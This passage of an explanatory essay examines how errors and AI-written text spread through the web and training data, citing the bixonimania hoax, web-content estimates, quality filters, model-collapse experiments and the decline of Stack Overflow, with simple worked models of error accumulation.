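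Snoswell and colleagues gave the models the words that had surrounded the phrase in print, so their test showed that the models had learned it, but not that a chatbot would use it when someone asked about microscopes. The models may have learned such a rare phrase because almost no page contradicted it. A false boiling point for water, by contrast, would have to compete with thousands of correct ones.

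Errors can spread faster through search. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called "bixonimania", supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. In early 2024 her team put two blog posts and two fake studies about it online, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Within weeks of the studies appearing, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were describing the condition as real, Futurism reports. The chatbots had probably found the pages by searching, because training a new model usually takes longer than a few weeks.

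*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India later cited the fake studies in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which retracted their paper once the hoax came out. Here, too, a person wrote the original falsehood. Each step of the loop has therefore happened, but neither case shows a model's own mistake reaching a later model.

### When errors build up and when they fade

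Even a complete loop would not necessarily make shared sources worse, because people also add correct AI-written material. Let *E* be the share of a source that is wrong. In each round, newly accepted material replaces a share *s* of the source, and a fraction *A* of the new material is wrong. After the round, the share that is wrong is

E′ = (1 − s)E + sA

Suppose 5% of the answers on a question-and-answer site are wrong, and each round replaces 20% of the site's answers with newly accepted ones. Suppose also that, as in the first worked example, evaluators accept 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and 16% of the answers they accept are wrong. The site's error share then rises to 7.2% after one round and 9.0% after two, and eventually approaches 16%.

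If the AI model gets only 5% of its answers wrong instead of 30%, and the evaluators stay the same, about 2.3% of the accepted answers are wrong. The site then improves, because the new answers are better than the ones they replace. The turning point comes when the new material is exactly as error-prone as the old. If *m* is the model's error rate, and *a* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers that evaluators accept, this happens when

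m/(1 − m) × f/a = E/(1 − E)

For these evaluators and a site that is 5% wrong, *m* is 10.6%, so they can improve the site with a model that is wrong twice as often as the site. Evaluators who accepted right and wrong answers equally often would need a model at least as accurate as the site.

So far *A* has stayed fixed, which means that learning from a worse site does not make later models less accurate. The last row of the table includes that effect by assuming that each extra percentage point of error in the site raises *A* by half a point. The third row instead assumes that volunteers correct a tenth of the old errors in each round.

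| Newly accepted material | Site's error share after one round | After two rounds | After five rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% wrong | 7.2% | 9.0% | 12.4% | 16% |
| 2.3% wrong | 4.5% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 16% wrong, and volunteers correct old errors | 6.8% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| 16% wrong at first, then more as the site gets worse | 7.2% | 9.2% | 14.0% | 27% |

Feedback makes little difference at first but a large one in the long run. If each extra point of error on the site added a full point or more to *A*, errors would keep building up instead of levelling off. The microscopy phrase suggests the feedback is real, but one phrase isn't enough to estimate its strength. Models also learn from many sources, so errors on one site may have little effect on them.

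### How much of the web AI writes

The other unknown is how quickly AI-written material is replacing human-written material. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated this from 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected the results for the detectors' mistakes, partly by measuring how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text.

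An estimated 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses.

Other estimates measure different things. Visokay and colleagues cite the company Graphite, which found that the AI-written share of newly published English articles stayed roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. Both findings can be right. For example, if half of new articles and a fifth of existing pages are AI-written, each new batch raises the overall share even if the share of new articles stays the same. The Pew Research Center looked at existing pages, but only English ones, and didn't correct for the detector's mistakes.

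The 24% includes pages that people wrote and had AI polish, and much of the AI-written text may be correct, so the figure isn't a measure of errors. The site's owner may also have been the only person who approved the text. Visokay and colleagues attribute almost four fifths of the increase to the websites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. The share was 11.6% among the most central sites, which include Wikimedia's and the Internet Archive. Sources with active communities of evaluators may therefore be changing more slowly than the web as a whole.

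### What developers' filters remove

Developers filter Common Crawl before training on it. Leading companies disclose little about how they choose their data, so most of the evidence comes from open projects. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the developers of several large open collections use similar rules to remove pages with little meaningful text, and that developers commonly block whole websites they consider low-quality or harmful. Many projects also use a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested one public set of filters and found that they removed most pages containing text inserted by outsiders, but some of these pages passed every stage.

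These filters mainly assess form. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) examined a collection of Portuguese web pages and found that two widely used quality filters removed text that was harder for language models to predict than the text they kept. This helps remove garbled pages and lists of keywords, but a false claim in clear, conventional prose is easy to predict, so such a filter would probably keep it. Reber and Schwarz's students similarly trusted statements in colours that were easy to read.

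AI-written text often has the form that filters select for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that learned quality classifiers failed to separate generated text from genuine text, and that the amount of generated text that passed varied greatly between sets of filters.

Developers can also give trusted sources more weight. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, it sampled Wikipedia much more heavily, relative to its size, than Common Crawl. This reduces the influence of the hair salon's website, but it also gives more weight to any error that Wikipedia's editors miss.

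Developers deliberately include some AI-written text in training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies how to have a model rewrite web pages in more useful formats, such as tutorials. Rewriting can make a badly written explanation clearer, but false claims remain unless the model happens to correct them, and they may look more authoritative in a tutorial than they did in a forum post.

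### Model collapse

"Model collapse" is the best-known warning about training on AI-written text, but it is a different problem from the spread of accepted errors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define it as a process in which models trained on earlier models' output gradually stop reflecting the original data. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to what people wrote.

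Rare things can disappear by chance. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a particular rare disease, and a model that has learned this perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If the next model is trained only on those sentences, it will have no information about the disease, and neither will any model trained on its output. Collapse can happen this way even if every sentence in the data is true. Errors can also spread through a source without making it less varied.

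Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text produced by the one before. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

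Developers usually keep their old data, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the training data with each new model's output and adding that output to the existing data. The experiment trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When the data was replaced, the models got steadily worse at predicting the original stories. When it accumulated, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was simply the text that existed before the first model was trained.

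They also proved a version of the result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to data. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after *n* generations the total is *n* times the first generation's error. With accumulation, new output makes up an ever smaller part of the data, and the total is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first generation's error. However many generations follow, this never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations the error is ten times as large with replacement, but at most 1.55 times as large with accumulation.

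Training on accumulated data limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites research in which a model trained on accumulated data did worse than one trained only on real data, because so much of the accumulated data was synthetic. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

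Keeping older data in the training set preserves variety but does not remove errors. If each generation of models learned only from the previous one's output, a phrase as rare as "vegetative electron microscopy" would probably have disappeared, along with rare but correct information. Developers who keep training on the same old web pages preserve both, so someone has to identify the errors before they can be removed.

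### Filtering with an imperfect judge

Developers often have a person or another model reject bad synthetic data before they train on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when this judge, or verifier, is slightly wrong. They generated data with a linear model, kept the data that agreed with the verifier's beliefs, retrained the model on it, and repeated the process.

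Yi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the model's estimate converges to the verifier's. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and the model's first estimate is 9.5. If each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the model's estimate moves to 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81, approaching 11. Its error first falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then rises towards 1. A developer who stopped after one round would conclude that filtering worked, but a second round would make the model worse than the original.

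A biased verifier can still be worth using. A model that started at 14 would also end up at 11, which would reduce its error from 4 to 1. Filtering helps in the long run if the verifier is closer to the truth than the model was at the start. Similarly, a site's share of errors falls if newly accepted material is more accurate than the old.

Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model learned to draw handwritten digits from only 500 real images. A strong verifier kept the best tenth of the model's drawings in each round. After 40 rounds, the model scored 21.2 on an image-quality measure where lower is better, close to the 17.6 scored by a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the drawings deteriorated badly. With a weaker verifier, they stopped improving early or began to get worse.

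Their experiment with a language model is less informative about plausible errors, because the verifier had reference summaries to check against. A small model summarised news articles, and the verifier kept the summaries that shared the most words with the references. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Most filters for web text have no such references, and a judge that prefers fluent writing would make the model more fluent, whether or not what it wrote was true.

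Comparing several models' answers can work better for some errors. In the audit described in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, keeping only the references that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. Models that invent references independently seldom invent the same one. The method might become less reliable if an invented reference spread widely enough for several models to learn it or find it by searching.

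### Fewer people asking and answering

AI can also harm shared sources without adding errors to them, if people stop contributing. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow members asked 108,563 new questions in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and 25,566 in December 2024. Because December is a holiday month, the comparison may slightly exaggerate the decline, but not enough to explain it.

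ChatGPT is an obvious cause, since it answers programming questions immediately and doesn't close them as duplicates. Pang and colleagues say it accelerated the decline but don't call it the only cause. Yahoo Answers closed in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow also had the moderators' strike in 2023 and protests in 2024 over a deal letting OpenAI use its data. Some members may have left because of how the company treated them.

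Pang and colleagues also cite a study by Burtch and colleagues, which found that after ChatGPT's release, daily visits to Stack Overflow fell by 12% and questions fell by more than 10%. Reddit's discussion communities held up better, possibly because their members also come to socialize. Some of the lost questions may have had little value. Another study that Pang and colleagues cite found that casual users' questions became more novel after the release, as one would expect if people took routine questions to the chatbot.

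Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 users of online communities. Participants increasingly used AI for convenience but still turned to communities for complex or ambiguous questions, or when trust mattered. The researchers recruited many participants through Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, so people who had already left these sites were probably underrepresented.

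When humans write a smaller share of new answers, the share of errors can rise or fall, depending on how often accepted AI answers are wrong. Suppose 4% of newly accepted human answers are wrong, and the human share of newly accepted answers drops from 80% to 40%, with AI writing the rest. If 16% of the accepted AI answers are wrong, the overall error share rises from 6.4% to 11.2%. If 2.3% are wrong, the overall error share falls from 3.7% to 3.0%.

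The error share doesn't measure what is missing from public sources. When a programmer works out with a chatbot why a newly released piece of software keeps crashing, nobody else can look up the answer. The chatbot's owner may be able to train on the conversation, and Shumailov and colleagues expect records of people's real interactions with language models to become increasingly valuable as training data. The owner's next model might then be able to give the solution, which would be missing from the public Stack Overflow data that other developers train on.

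Communities also lose people who would have corrected mistakes as the volunteers in the table above did. Experienced members are especially hard to replace because they often know enough to recognise a plausible wrong answer without looking everything up.
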